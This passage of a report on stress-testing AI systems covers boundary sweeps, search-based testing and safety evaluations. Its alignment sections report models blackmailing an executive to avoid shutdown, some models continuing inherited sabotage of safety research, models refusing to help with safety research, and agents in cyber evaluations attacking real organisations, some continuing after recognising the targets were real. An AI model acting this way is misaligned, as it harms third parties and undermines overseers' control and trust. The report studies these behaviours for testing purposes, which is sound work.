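At 10 turns, the right-hand side is −4.8, so the odds are e^(−4.8), or about 0.0082, and p is about 0.8%. Each extra turn multiplies the odds by e^0.02, or about 1.02, so the odds double about every 35 turns.

The tolerance of 1% corresponds to log-odds of ln(0.01/0.99), which is −4.595. The curve reaches that value when n is (5.0 − 4.595)/0.02, or about 20 turns, so the company's claim is only just true at its stated limit.

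The failure rate rises so slowly with conversation length that a small error in estimating it moves the boundary a long way. If the odds of failure were 10% higher at every length, the assistant would exceed the tolerance after 15 turns, and chance alone could produce an error of that size even with 10,000 conversations at each length. The boundary also depends on the tolerance. It would be at about 41 turns with a tolerance of 1.5%, and at nine turns with a tolerance of 0.8%.

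An 80-turn conversation has eight times as many replies as a ten-turn one, but its failure rate is only four times as high, so the average failure rate per reply falls from about 0.08% to 0.04%. The sweep therefore does not show that the assistant gets worse as a conversation goes on. To find out whether it does, the company should record the turn at which each unsupported dose appears. If most of them come late, the assistant may be losing track of earlier messages, which engineers could try to fix.

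Other systems do seem to deteriorate, as in the conversation tests by Cisco and Anthropic described earlier. *Adversarial Moral Stress Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) also reports degradation over several rounds of hostile conversation that single-round tests did not show. Its tests covered GPT-4o, DeepSeek-v3 and LLaMA-3-8B, and measured variation, rare bad outcomes and drift from round to round.

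Length is also hard to separate from difficulty. Real conversations tend to be longer when the user's problem is complicated, so a sweep that used them would combine the two effects. The company therefore keeps the types of question the same at every length, although this may make some of its longer conversations seem padded.

### Gradual boundaries, abrupt ones and isolated failures

The assistant's boundary is gradual because its failure rate rises slowly as the conversation gets longer. Other boundaries are abrupt. For example, the failure rate may jump from one turn to the next if the software around a model deletes the oldest messages once a conversation reaches a certain length.

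An abrupt boundary takes much less testing to locate than a gradual one, because the tester can keep halving the interval. If the system is safe at turn 1 and unsafe at turn 80, the tester tries turn 40, then 20 or 60 depending on the result. Seven tests are enough to find the exact turn. Each test needs fairly few conversations, because a failure rate of 1% is easy to distinguish from one of 50%.

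Halving assumes that once the system starts to fail, it keeps failing at every higher value. A fitted curve that can only rise or only fall makes a similar assumption. Both methods can miss an isolated region of failures. Suppose a product sends messages of up to 500 words to its model whole and splits longer ones into parts. A bug makes it lose the last line of any message between 500 and 600 words, and in a hospital letter that line may contain the dose. Tests at 100, 200, 400 and 800 words would not reveal the bug, and a curve fitted to the results would predict a low failure rate at 550.

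Random testing might find the bug. If a failing region takes up a fraction f of the range, k randomly chosen points will all miss it with probability

(1 − f)ᵏ

The faulty region takes up a tenth of the range from 0 to 1,000 words, so ten random lengths would miss it 35% of the time. The tester would need 29 lengths to bring that below 5%. It takes less work to ask the engineers where the software's behavior changes, and then run boundary-value tests at 500 words. The tester should also compare each measured rate with the fitted curve, since a single point far above the curve may mark a region worth exploring.

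### Combining conditions in pairs

A system may cope with a long conversation and with a pasted hospital letter but fail when it meets both. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, so testers often settle for pairwise testing, which covers every pair of values at least once. For example, four conditions with three values each have 81 combinations, but nine tests cover all the pairs:

| Test | Turns | Message | English | Patient |
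|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Short | Fluent | User |
| 2 | 1 | 150 words | Some mistakes | Pregnant user |
| 3 | 1 | Pasted letter | Many mistakes | Another adult |
| 4 | 10 | Short | Some mistakes | Another adult |
| 5 | 10 | 150 words | Many mistakes | User |
| 6 | 10 | Pasted letter | Fluent | Pregnant user |
| 7 | 20 | Short | Many mistakes | Pregnant user |
| 8 | 20 | 150 words | Fluent | Another adult |
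| 9 | 20 | Pasted letter | Some mistakes | User |

This cuts the number of tests from 81 to 9. At 1,000 conversations per test, the company would run 9,000 conversations instead of 81,000. The reduction grows quickly with the number of conditions. The earlier example of ten conditions with five values each has nearly ten million combinations, but fewer than 100 tests can cover every pair of values from different conditions. At least 25 tests are necessary, because any two conditions have 25 combinations of values.

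Pairwise testing can miss failures that need three conditions at once. No test in the table has a pregnant user who pastes a letter into a 20-turn conversation, though the assistant could easily overlook the pregnancy there. Testers can manually add combinations that look dangerous, or cover every set of three values, which takes at least 27 tests here.

### Searching for frontier pairs

A tester plans pairwise tests in advance. In a guided search, a program uses the results so far to choose the next test. Guided search takes more computing, but it can find failures that nobody thought to list.

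Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, introduced a search tool called DeepJanus. It looks for frontier pairs, meaning two similar inputs of which the system handles one correctly and fails on the other. They tried it on software that steers a simulated car, where the search works as follows:

1. Take a road on which the car stays in its lane, copy it, and bend the copy slightly.
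2. Simulate the car on both roads. Score each one by how close the car came to leaving its lane, with a negative score if it left.
3. Multiply the two scores. If the product is negative, the car stayed in its lane on one road and left it on the other, so the roads form a frontier pair. If it is positive, a smaller product means the pair is closer to the frontier.
4. Favour pairs that are at the frontier or close to it, whose two roads are very similar, and that differ from the pairs already found.
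5. Bend the roads in the favoured pairs again, and repeat.

The preference for new pairs in step 4 matters because the search could otherwise return hundreds of versions of the same bend.

The engineers then check whether the failing roads are inside the system's domain. For the car's speed of 15 miles per hour, American design guidelines recommend curves with a radius of at least 47 feet. The search found 142 frontier roads on which a well-trained car left its lane. Only one of them met the guideline, by less than five inches, so almost all of this car's failures were outside the system's domain. A car trained on a single winding road failed on 229 frontier roads, of which 56 met the guideline.

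The tool gave a less clear result for handwritten-digit classifiers. Paid crowdworkers could still read 69 of 90 frontier images that a good classifier had misclassified, compared with 82 of 90 for a poor one. The good classifier therefore still failed on many images inside its domain, though people were much less confident about reading them.

For the medicines assistant, a frontier pair could be two conversations that differ in a single sentence, where only one leads to an unsupported dose. Such a pair would help engineers find the cause, but it would be harder to search for than a pair for the car. Testers can use the car's position to measure how close it came to failing, but they would have no such measure to guide this search because a dose is either supported or not. They would also have to run both conversations many times, as with CheckList's paired questions.

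### Searching for the most likely failure

DeepJanus ignores how likely an input is to occur, which is a problem for systems that can almost always fail if circumstances are bad enough. No self-driving car can avoid an oncoming driver who swerves into it at the last moment, so learning that such a crash is possible is not very useful. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) instead search for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure.

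They start with a simulation of the system and its surroundings. At each time step t, something outside the system's control happens, such as a pilot starting to turn. Call this disturbance xₜ, and let p(xₜ | sₜ) be its probability in the current situation sₜ. Among the sequences that end in failure, the search looks for the one with the largest value of

p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × p(x₂ | s₂) × …

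A learning program acts as the adversary and chooses the disturbances. It receives a fixed reward if the simulation ends in failure. If the simulation ends without one, it receives a penalty equal to the miss distance, a measure of how far the system was from failing, which steers the program towards near misses and then failures. At each step before the end, it receives the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the program gets its highest total by causing a failure in the most likely way.

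The program explores using Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used in software that plays board games. It builds a tree of the choices it has tried and returns most often to the branches that have scored well, but it gives a bonus to those it has tried less often. When it reaches a new branch, it finishes the simulation with random choices and uses the result to update the scores of the branches it followed.

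Lee and his co-authors applied this to prototypes of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when aircraft get too close. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found failures in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. In a comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random simulation with the same computing time found none.

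These are not failure rates, because the encounters started in positions likely to lead to trouble and an adversary then tried to cause a collision. In separate studies with up to 75 million simulated encounters, ACAS X reduced the risk of a near mid-air collision by 17–54% compared with TCAS, the system it was designed to replace.

In several of the failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that pilots took to respond, so an instruction to climb sent the lower aircraft towards the other one. In some three-aircraft encounters, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and the system told all three to follow the same climb rate. Tests with only two aircraft could not have revealed this second problem, which the developers already knew about and were working on.

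The team also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side, looking for encounters in which only one failed. Starting from 2,700 encounters each time, the search found 28 sequences in which only ACAS X failed and 39 in which only TCAS did. A developer could compare two versions of a product this way to find what an update has broken.

When the search finds no failure, there may be none, or the program may have missed one. Which failure counts as most likely also depends on the probabilities in the simulation. The researchers thought real pilots would make sudden, aggressive manoeuvres even more rarely than their model predicted, partly because the simulation left out the early warnings pilots receive about nearby traffic. The simulated sensors made no errors and the simulated pilots always obeyed after a delay, neither of which is guaranteed in real flight. Simulation was only part of the evidence. *Aircraft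 Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) describes two major rounds of flight tests during development, followed by a nine-month evaluation in flights across the United States.

### Searching with language models

Several recent tools apply similar searches to language models. *ProbeLLM* (2026) uses Monte Carlo tree search to generate questions with verified answers, concentrating on areas where the model keeps failing or that the search has barely explored. *Adaptive Distraction* (2025) searches altered versions of a question for those that lower the model's success rate, giving priority to versions that need fewer rounds of changes. Lin and colleagues' tool for testing customer-service agents learns which alterations to favour from the tests it has already run. In one experiment, it could try only 400 of the 11,466 possible combinations of 126 rules and 91 ways of altering a test.

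A simpler approach is to choose inputs that differ from those already tested. *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications* (Yoon, Feldt and Yoo, 2025) applied this to prompt templates, the fixed text into which an application inserts a user's input, and found failures with fewer tests.

The scoring rules described for these tools give credit for failure or novelty, but no extra credit for failures that users are likely to cause. Weighting failures by probability, as was done for ACAS X, would be difficult because a developer would need a model of what people type. Lee's team had a comparable model of how aircraft move, based on radar data from across American airspace. After launch, a developer could build a rough model from records of real conversations. Until then, the tester can at least judge whether an ordinary user might write each failing input.

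### Changing the topic or the form of a request

Some conditions have no natural order, so a tester can't sweep them. Topic is one. Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *aiXamine*, ran 46 safety, security and privacy tests on 121 language models and broke the results down into 215 categories, such as topics and types of attack. They then measured the gap between each model's best and worst category within a test:

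| Area | Average gap between best and worst category (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Resisting attempts to bypass safeguards | 47.0 |
| Answering harmless questions | 41.1 |
| Handling harmful requests | 16.8 |
| Coping with unusual styles of writing | 13.6 |

In one test, Grok 3 scored above 90 in two safety categories but below 70 in three others. Part of each gap between best and worst scores is chance, because noisy scores will differ even if a model is equally good at everything, but chance is unlikely to explain an average gap of 47 points. A model that resists one type of attack may therefore fail against another, so testers have to try each type separately.

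All the tests were in English. Deniz and colleagues warn that safety may be substantially worse in languages with little safety training data, but they did not measure this.

Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, taught models something close to a new language, through extra training or examples in the prompt. They used a fixed rule to rewrite text in an unfamiliar form without changing its meaning. They then compared the models' usefulness and safety on ordinary and rewritten requests.

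The models mostly remained useful but gave harmful replies more often. GPT-4.1 mini scored 89% on ordinary science questions and 90% on rewritten ones, while its rate of harmful replies rose from 13.3% to 74.3%. Gemini 3 Flash lost at most about 7 percentage points on any of three ability tests, but its rate of harmful replies rose from 2.3% to 43%. Claude 4 Sonnet's rate rose from zero to 12%.

The extra training for GPT-4.1 mini included some harmful examples, which may have raised its rate of harmful replies. The researchers therefore also trained Llama 3 8B on harmless rewritten text alone. It gave harmful replies to 1.7% of requests in ordinary text and 40.3% of rewritten ones. The low rate on ordinary text shows that the training had not simply removed the model's safeguards. The model had learned to read the new form without learning to refuse requests written in it. Each rate comes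 from 100 requests, repeated over three runs. The researchers say their conclusions apply mainly to this kind of controlled rewriting, not to everything real users do.

They also swept one condition by adding increasing amounts of random noise to the rewritten text. These are the results for Llama 3 8B with two of the three kinds of noise they tried, here called A and B:

| Noise | Harmful replies, A | Science questions right, A | Harmful replies, B | Science questions right, B |
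|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64.3% | 59.7% | 65.7% | 59.7% |
| 10% | 54.3% | 34.0% | 66.7% | 32.7% |
| 15% | 52.0% | 14.0% | 58.0% | 14.3% |
| 20% | 18.0% | 5.0% | 60.7% | 3.0% |
| 30% | 5.7% | 0.7% | 45.0% | 1.0% |
| 40% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 36.0% | 0.7% |

With noise A, harmful replies fell abruptly between 15% and 20%, whereas with noise B they declined gradually and were still at 36% when the model could answer almost no science questions. Noise A had probably just stopped the model from understanding the requests, but a tester who measured only harmful replies might conclude that it had made the model safe.

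## Testing beyond the stated limits

A boundary sweep goes a little way past the stated domain to find where a system starts to fail. Testers have other reasons to go much further. Users will go beyond the stated limits anyway. The medicines company says its assistant is for adults' medicines, but parents will still ask about their children. Failures far outside the domain can also expose a defect that does damage inside it, as they did in Barlas's simulated epidemic. Finally, two systems with the same scores on ordinary tests can behave very differently under stress, and only a stress test will reveal the difference.

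### Equal on ordinary tests, different under stress

Developers usually judge a model on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but is kept back for testing. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, pointed out that this can fail to distinguish between different models. A training process is underspecified if it could produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data. The model it produces then depends on arbitrary details, such as the random seed, a number that determines the model's starting values.

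Their simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, the number of cases grows at a daily rate of

r = β − 1/D

where β is the number of people each infected person infects per day, and D is the number of days they stay infectious. Early case counts reveal r, but not β or D. Suppose r is 0.2, which means that cases grow by about 22% a day. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 fits the data, and so does a β of 0.7 with a D of 2. In the standard model of an epidemic, the largest share of the population infected at any one time is

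1 − (1 + ln(βD)) / (βD)

This is 30% for the first pair of values and 4.5% for the second. The early data don't favour either forecast, so a program's forecast depends on where its search started.

The same thing happens with real AI systems. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, using identical data and methods and changing only the random seed. They then tested every copy on ordinary photographs and on more difficult ones:

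| Photographs | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% | 0.2 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |

The copies scored almost the same on ordinary photographs, but their scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated ones. Scores on ordinary photographs also did little to predict which copies would score best on altered ones. A developer who picked the copy with the best ordinary score would have been choosing more or less at random for pixelated photographs.

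A larger classifier with far more training data did much better, averaging 55.5% on pixelated photographs. But its copies still varied by 0.8 points on these and by 1.9 points on photographs with altered contrast, compared with 0.1 points on ordinary ones. The copies shared all but the last stage of their training, so copies trained completely separately might have varied more.

Underspecification explains the differences between copies, but not why they all did so badly on pixelated photographs. Sometimes every model learns the same misleading cue from the training data. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors draw around suspicious marks. Retraining it with a new seed would probably not have helped, because the ink predicted the diagnosis in the training pictures. When the copies differ, however, the developer can run the stress test on several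 and keep the best one, often without losing accuracy on ordinary tests.

This work is from 2020, and few developers could afford to repeat it by training one of today's largest language models 50 times. The chemistry tests described earlier show a similar pattern: GPT-5.5 and GPT-6-Luna were equally resistant to attack on their own but not inside the same scaffold. Those two models differ in much more than a seed, so underspecification need not be the cause. Whatever the cause, a stress test result applies only to the particular model tested, and a developer who retrains the model has to repeat the test even if the ordinary scores have not changed.

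### Three kinds of stress test

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish three kinds of test that can reveal such differences:

| Test | What the tester does | Example for the medicines assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Stratified | Splits ordinary test data into groups and compares the results | Compare failure rates for users with fluent and less fluent English |
| Shifted | Draws new test data from different conditions | Use conversations about children's medicines |
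| Contrastive | Changes one thing in an input and compares the two outputs | Ask the same question about a patient of 30 and a patient of 3 |

They use "stress test" more broadly than this report does, since a stratified test may stay within the stated domain. Contrastive tests include the invariance tests in CheckList.

D'Amour and colleagues tried all three kinds of test. For the stratified test, they trained ten copies of a model that identifies skin conditions and compared the copies' accuracy on different skin types. Accuracy varied more between copies on some skin types than it did overall. For one of the darker types, the extra variation was unlikely to be chance, though they call the result exploratory. For the shifted test, they gave ten copies of an eye disease model photographs from a type of camera that was not in the training data. The copies' accuracy varied more than on the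 standard test. The relationship between confidence and accuracy was nearly the same in two of the copies for the four familiar types of camera, but clearly different for the fifth.

The contrastive test used versions of BERT, an early language model. The researchers asked each version whether "a doctor is walking" was closer in meaning to "a woman is walking" or "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. Some versions' answers closely followed the share of women in each profession, while others' followed it much less closely. Yet all the versions scored about equally well on the ordinary task of judging how similar two sentences are.

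A shifted test measures the overall failure rate in the new conditions but can obscure which inputs caused the failures. A contrastive test can link a failure to a single change, but only if someone thought to test that change. The medicines company could reasonably start with the shifted test, then use contrastive tests to investigate any failures.

### Choosing the stress and checking that it happened

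The conditions outside a stated domain are endless, so the tester has to choose which to test. The medicines company would learn more from testing its assistant in conversations with parents, who will certainly use it, than from asking about doses for horses or writing in Latin. Testers can find useful conditions in complaints, records of real conversations, and groups of people just outside the stated limits. When the company tests one condition outside the domain, it should keep the others inside, with fluent English, short conversations and a working formulary. Otherwise it will not know which departure caused a failure.

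The tester next chooses how severe the test should be. The assistant can easily notice that it is outside its domain when a parent writes "my son is six and weighs 20 kilos". This is much harder to notice if the parent writes "he's still got a temperature, how much can he have?", unless an earlier message mentions the child's age. Extreme severity can make a test uninformative, as with the noise that stopped a model from understanding requests at all. A tester can avoid this by using several levels of severity and checking that a person could still recognise the right response at each.

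Testers also have to check that the stress reached the system. *EAST* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of simulated robots, gives an unusually clear account of how to do this. The team introduced faults while two kinds of robot control software carried out six tasks, such as passing a block from one robot arm to the other. The eight types of fault included hiding an object from the camera, changing how slippery it was, swapping two objects in the instructions and delaying one arm. The researchers set sensible limits for each type rather than putting them all on a common scale of severity, because there is no obvious way to compare a slippery block with a late arm.

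Ordering a fault does not guarantee that it occurs, so Tian and colleagues checked records of the simulation for evidence that it had. They also checked that the robot had met the situation the fault was supposed to create. If a fault makes one arm let go too early during a handover, but the robot gets stuck before the handover, the robot's failure to drop the block is no evidence of safety. In the main comparison, the numbers at each stage were:

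| Stage | Tests | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | 600 | – |
| Valid, with evidence that the fault occurred | 515 | 86% |
| Robot exposed to the intended challenge | 392 | 76% |
| Robot broke a safety rule | 182 | 46% |

The robots broke a rule in 30% of the planned tests, 35% of the valid tests and 46% of the tests that challenged them. All three figures are correct, but only the last measures how well the robots coped with the challenge. Reporting the 30% figure would make them look safer, because it includes tests that did not work.

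Another 600 tests used random variations that came with the simulator. The robots broke no safety rules, but they faced none of the intended challenges, so the number of violations alone could make them seem very safe. To check for the opposite mistake, Tian and colleagues ran a separate experiment of 1,600 tests in which the fault made no effective change. Their scoring program reported no safety failures caused by a fault.

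EAST was no better than simpler methods at finding failures. Choosing suitable faults at random led to 197 violations and 39 distinct patterns of failure, while EAST led to 182 and 27. But EAST covered more of the 74 possible combinations of task, control software and fault, producing valid tests for 63 in each of five rounds, compared with between 53 and 59 for random choice. All the tests were simulations, and real objects may behave differently on contact, so the percentages are not estimates for robots in a factory.

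### Fixing the outcome scale beforehand

Outside the stated domain, a tester who has not decided what counts as a failure will be tempted to decide after seeing the results. EAST assigns every run to one of six outcomes, and the testers write the rules for these before the first run. The same scale works for the medicines assistant with little change:

| Outcome | Simulated robot | Medicines assistant |
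|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure error | The simulator crashes | The test software crashes |
| Invalid test | No evidence that the fault occurred | The simulated parent never mentions a child |
| No trigger | The robot never reaches the point where the fault matters | The conversation ends before anyone asks about a dose |
| Ordinary failure | The robot fails at the task without breaking a safety rule | The assistant answers a different question |
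| Defended | The robot stops, avoids the danger or recovers | The assistant refers the parent to a pharmacist |
| Safety failure | The robot breaks a safety rule | The assistant gives an unsupported dose |

The scale treats task success and safety separately. In 82 of EAST's 182 safety failures, the robot still completed its task. In one, the instruction "place the container on the plate" had become "place the plate on the container". The robot released the container in the wrong place and later put it on the plate, as the original instruction required. A test that checked only the final position would have recorded a success. Some readers may doubt that setting a container down a few centimetres out of place is a safety matter. The count of 82 depends on how a safety failure is defined, which is another reason to publish the definitions in advance.

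When an AI system is tested outside its domain, the outcome to hope for is "defended". The system passes by failing safely, for example by declining to answer, rather than by answering correctly.

Suppose the medicines company runs 200 conversations in which a parent asks about a child's dose. It checks that the child's age appears before the question in every one, so all 200 are valid and expose the assistant to the challenge. The assistant refers the parent to a pharmacist or doctor in 140 conversations. In 36, it gives the correct dose but warns that it is meant only for adults' medicines. In the other 24, or 12%, it gives an unsupported dose.

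The 36 correct answers don't clearly belong at any point on the scale, so the company should have decided beforehand how to count them. The assistant passes 88% of the time if they count as passes and 70% if they don't. The 70% figure is the better guide, because the assistant gave a dose in 60 conversations, 24 of those doses (40%) were unsupported, and a parent who receives a dose can't tell whether it is supported. The company has also never claimed that the assistant can work out doses for children.

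A correct dose with a warning may help a worried parent more than a referral in the middle of the night. That is a good argument for extending the stated domain to children, but the company would then have to show that the assistant stays within the 1% tolerance on questions about them. Its failure rate on those questions is currently 12%.

The company's claim covers only adults, so the result does not refute it. The result shows that the company was right to exclude children, but also that the exclusion is not protecting them. The company needs a reliable fallback, which it can test with new conversations of the same kind.

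### Stress tests of a model's alignment

Alignment is how reliably an AI system pursues the goals people intend and stays within the limits they set. To stress-test alignment, testers usually give a model a reason or an opportunity to misbehave. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* explains that this is much harder than testing ability because the tester has to find out whether a model that can misbehave will do so.

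The best-known example is Anthropic's agentic misalignment study, which Lynch, Wright and colleagues published in June 2025. They tested 16 leading models from several developers in scenarios set at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model handles a company's email and learns from it that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

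These numbers attracted a lot of attention, and they are fairly strongly open to the complaint that researchers find alarming behaviour by deliberately looking for it. Few models will be given an inbox that contains both news of their replacement and the means to prevent it. Anthropic acknowledged that it had left the models few other options, and that putting the important facts so close together may have made blackmail an unusually obvious choice. It also said it knew of no such behaviour in real use.

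Both sides can be right because they are arguing about different claims. If a developer claims that its model would never blackmail anyone, one run in which it does refutes the claim, however contrived the scenario. But the 96% applies only to that scenario and can't be used to derive a rate for ordinary office work. Evaluation awareness also affects the result. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real, the model resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it said it was a test.

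UK AISI instead simulated everyday work inside an AI company and looked for sabotage of safety research, which could make future models less safe without anyone noticing. The first round tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 on Souly's scenarios, described earlier, each of which gave the model chances to do the work badly on purpose. An AI judge flagged a few runs as sabotage, but people who read a sample of these found only false alarms. Typically, the model had a reasonable justification for doing something less than ideal.

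Two of the models, Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5, often refused to help. They refused most often when the research had certain aims, such as making models less inclined to preserve themselves. Threatening the model with replacement did not change the overall refusal rates. Sonnet 4.5 also refused to help the researchers format some of the scenario descriptions. Open refusal is not sabotage, but it gives a model fewer chances to sabotage, so a finding of no sabotage is less informative when refusals are frequent.

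The test itself caused some of the refusals. Another AI model, instructed to look for misalignment, played the user and the tools, and it sometimes turned a harmless task into a questionable one. For example, it changed the task of improving a model's mathematics into teaching the model to do pupils' homework for them. When the researchers removed the instruction to look for misalignment, Sonnet 4.5 refused less often, though the early Opus 4.5 refused slightly more. The severity of a stress test can therefore drift when another model applies it, and testers need to read some of the transcripts to check.

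That simulated user could also rewind a conversation and try again when the model refused or became suspicious, so a single test could have several endings. Souly reported results for the last ending, for any ending and for the average over all of them, since a model might misbehave in one ending and not in the others.

The second round, in April 2026, tested four newer models in 297 scenarios. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports that none of the four started any sabotage. The two newest, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, also hardly ever refused, so they had more chances to commit sabotage. In a more severe test, the institute then gave each model the record of a task that another model had already begun to sabotage, presented it as the tested model's own earlier work, and checked whether the model would continue the sabotage.

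| Model | Actively continued the sabotage |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% |

When Mythos Preview continued the sabotage after a history that included reasoning about it, its reasoning differed from what it told the user in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The institute doesn't know why Mythos Preview's rate was higher.

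The 7% does not estimate how often Mythos Preview sabotages research, because a model may never be in such a position. UK AISI argues that it could be, for instance when one model takes over a task from another. It also suggests that models that continue sabotage may be more likely to start it in untested situations, but calls that relationship unclear. For now, the result is most useful to companies that have several models work on the same task, since they can test whether each model will correct bad work it inherits.

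The tests found no unprompted sabotage, but a model might sabotage research only when it is confident that nobody will catch it, and the scenarios cover only some kinds of research. When asked, models in both rounds could also recognise the sabotage scenarios as tests, although models in the first round had mistaken simulated ordinary coding tasks for real use.

Anthropic's study found misbehaviour in most runs and the institute's tests found almost none, but the results are compatible. Anthropic combined a threat with an obvious means of preventing it, while the institute used much milder pressure in more ordinary work. When the institute increased the pressure, some misbehaviour appeared.

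### When a stress test does harm

A stress test puts a system into conditions where nobody expects it to be dependable. If the system can act on the real world, the test can cause the harm it was meant to prevent. In July 2026, two organisations with long experience of testing disclosed or discovered that their own tests had done this.

The first case was the UK AISI test mentioned earlier, which ran without the developers' cyber classifiers. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute was comparing two simulated computer networks by asking seven models to solve a security exercise on them in 122 runs. It had given the models internet access so that they could download tools. In ten of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, the agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. The most serious was an attempt to get harmful code into a public software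 project, but a human reviewer rejected the code. The institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed, as Scientific American also reported.

Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of the 43 runs in which it took part. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions belonged to one long sequence by a single agent. The runs were also not independent, because later agents found and reused accounts and materials that earlier ones had left behind. Nine runs out of 43 is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 goes out of bounds in such exercises.

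The test also pushed the agents towards misbehaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise without going outside it, but agents also went outside in runs where they had everything they needed. The institute had not told the agents not to direct actions at people on the internet, because it had not thought this necessary with models trained to be safe. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and did not reconsider soon enough. There was some warning on 21 July, four days before the first of these actions, when UK AISI reported finding cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability.

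Anthropic describes its case in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). After OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found six in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the tests for it.

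The three models behaved differently when they found signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real in all four runs and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected this early in its run but persuaded itself that everything was simulated. An unreleased research model eventually concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic says this is consistent with newer models behaving better, but warns that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

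Anthropic considers the incidents closer to a failure of the test harness and its operation than to a failure of alignment. That is fair for the early part of each run, when the models had good reason to believe their instructions. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after working out that the system was real. Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever it believed about its surroundings.

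Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that rate does not measure how Claude behaves when it encounters a real system, because it may never have encountered one in most of the runs. The delay in detecting the incidents is more worrying. The earliest were in April, and Anthropic found them only when it went looking in late July. The two organisations it had managed to contact had not noticed anything.

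The two accounts suggest much the same precautions for anyone who runs a stress test with an agent:

- Check from inside the test environment, before the first run, what the agent can reach. A contract or a setting that says there is no internet access is not enough, particularly when another company runs the environment.
- Limit what the agent can do by technical means, on the assumption that it will try to go further than it should.
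- Make sure the task has a solution within the rules, and state those rules.
- Check that invented companies do not share a name with real ones. One of Anthropic's did, and the real company became the target.
- Watch the runs as they happen, with someone able to stop them. UK AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the alert, but the alert came from general security monitoring, three days after the first unsanctioned action.
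- Reconsider the precautions for each new generation of models.

Telling an agent exactly what is out of bounds makes misbehaviour less likely, as it did with GPT-6 Astra, so the results no longer show what the agent would do under vaguer instructions. Many real users will give vague instructions, and a tester may well want to study how the agent responds to them. Technical limits partly avoid this conflict, because the tester can leave the instructions vague while preventing the agent from affecting the outside world. But they also make the test less realistic. An agent without the internet lacks tools that a real attacker would have, and Anthropic says the field needs to discuss how to weigh that loss of realism against the risk.

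The medicines company faces the same problem on a smaller scale. If it tests the assistant with a pharmacy's ordering system, it should use a copy that records orders without sending them. It should also check where referrals go. If the assistant connects parents to a pharmacist on duty, the test with 200 conversations would have sent that pharmacist 140 referrals about fictional children while real parents waited for help.

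## How many runs are needed, and what the rates mean

The medicines company ran 10,000 conversations at each length in its boundary sweep. Most testers can run only a few hundred. Even if none of those fails, the system's failure rate may still be above the tolerance, because a system can pass a small test by luck.

### When every run is clean

If the runs are independent and the true failure rate is p, the probability that n runs all succeed is

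(1 − p)ⁿ

After n runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the rate at which n clean runs would have a 5% probability. It is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 299 clean runs the bound is just under 1%, because an assistant that fails in 1% of conversations would produce 299 clean ones slightly less than 5% of the time. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. Showing the rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour mentioned earlier for safety-critical tasks would take 300 million clean hours, or about 34,000 years.

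A test of 299 runs looks like a cheap way to support the company's claim, but the assistant would probably fail it. At ten turns its failure rate is about 0.8%, and at that rate 299 conversations come out clean only about 9% of the time. The company can allow some failures if it runs more conversations. Passing any of these tests would show a rate below 1% with 95% confidence:

| Runs | Most failures allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.8% |
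|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 74% | 9% |
| 473 | 1 | 92% | 11% |
| 773 | 3 | 99% | 13% |
| 6,700 | 53 | Nearly 100% | 50% |

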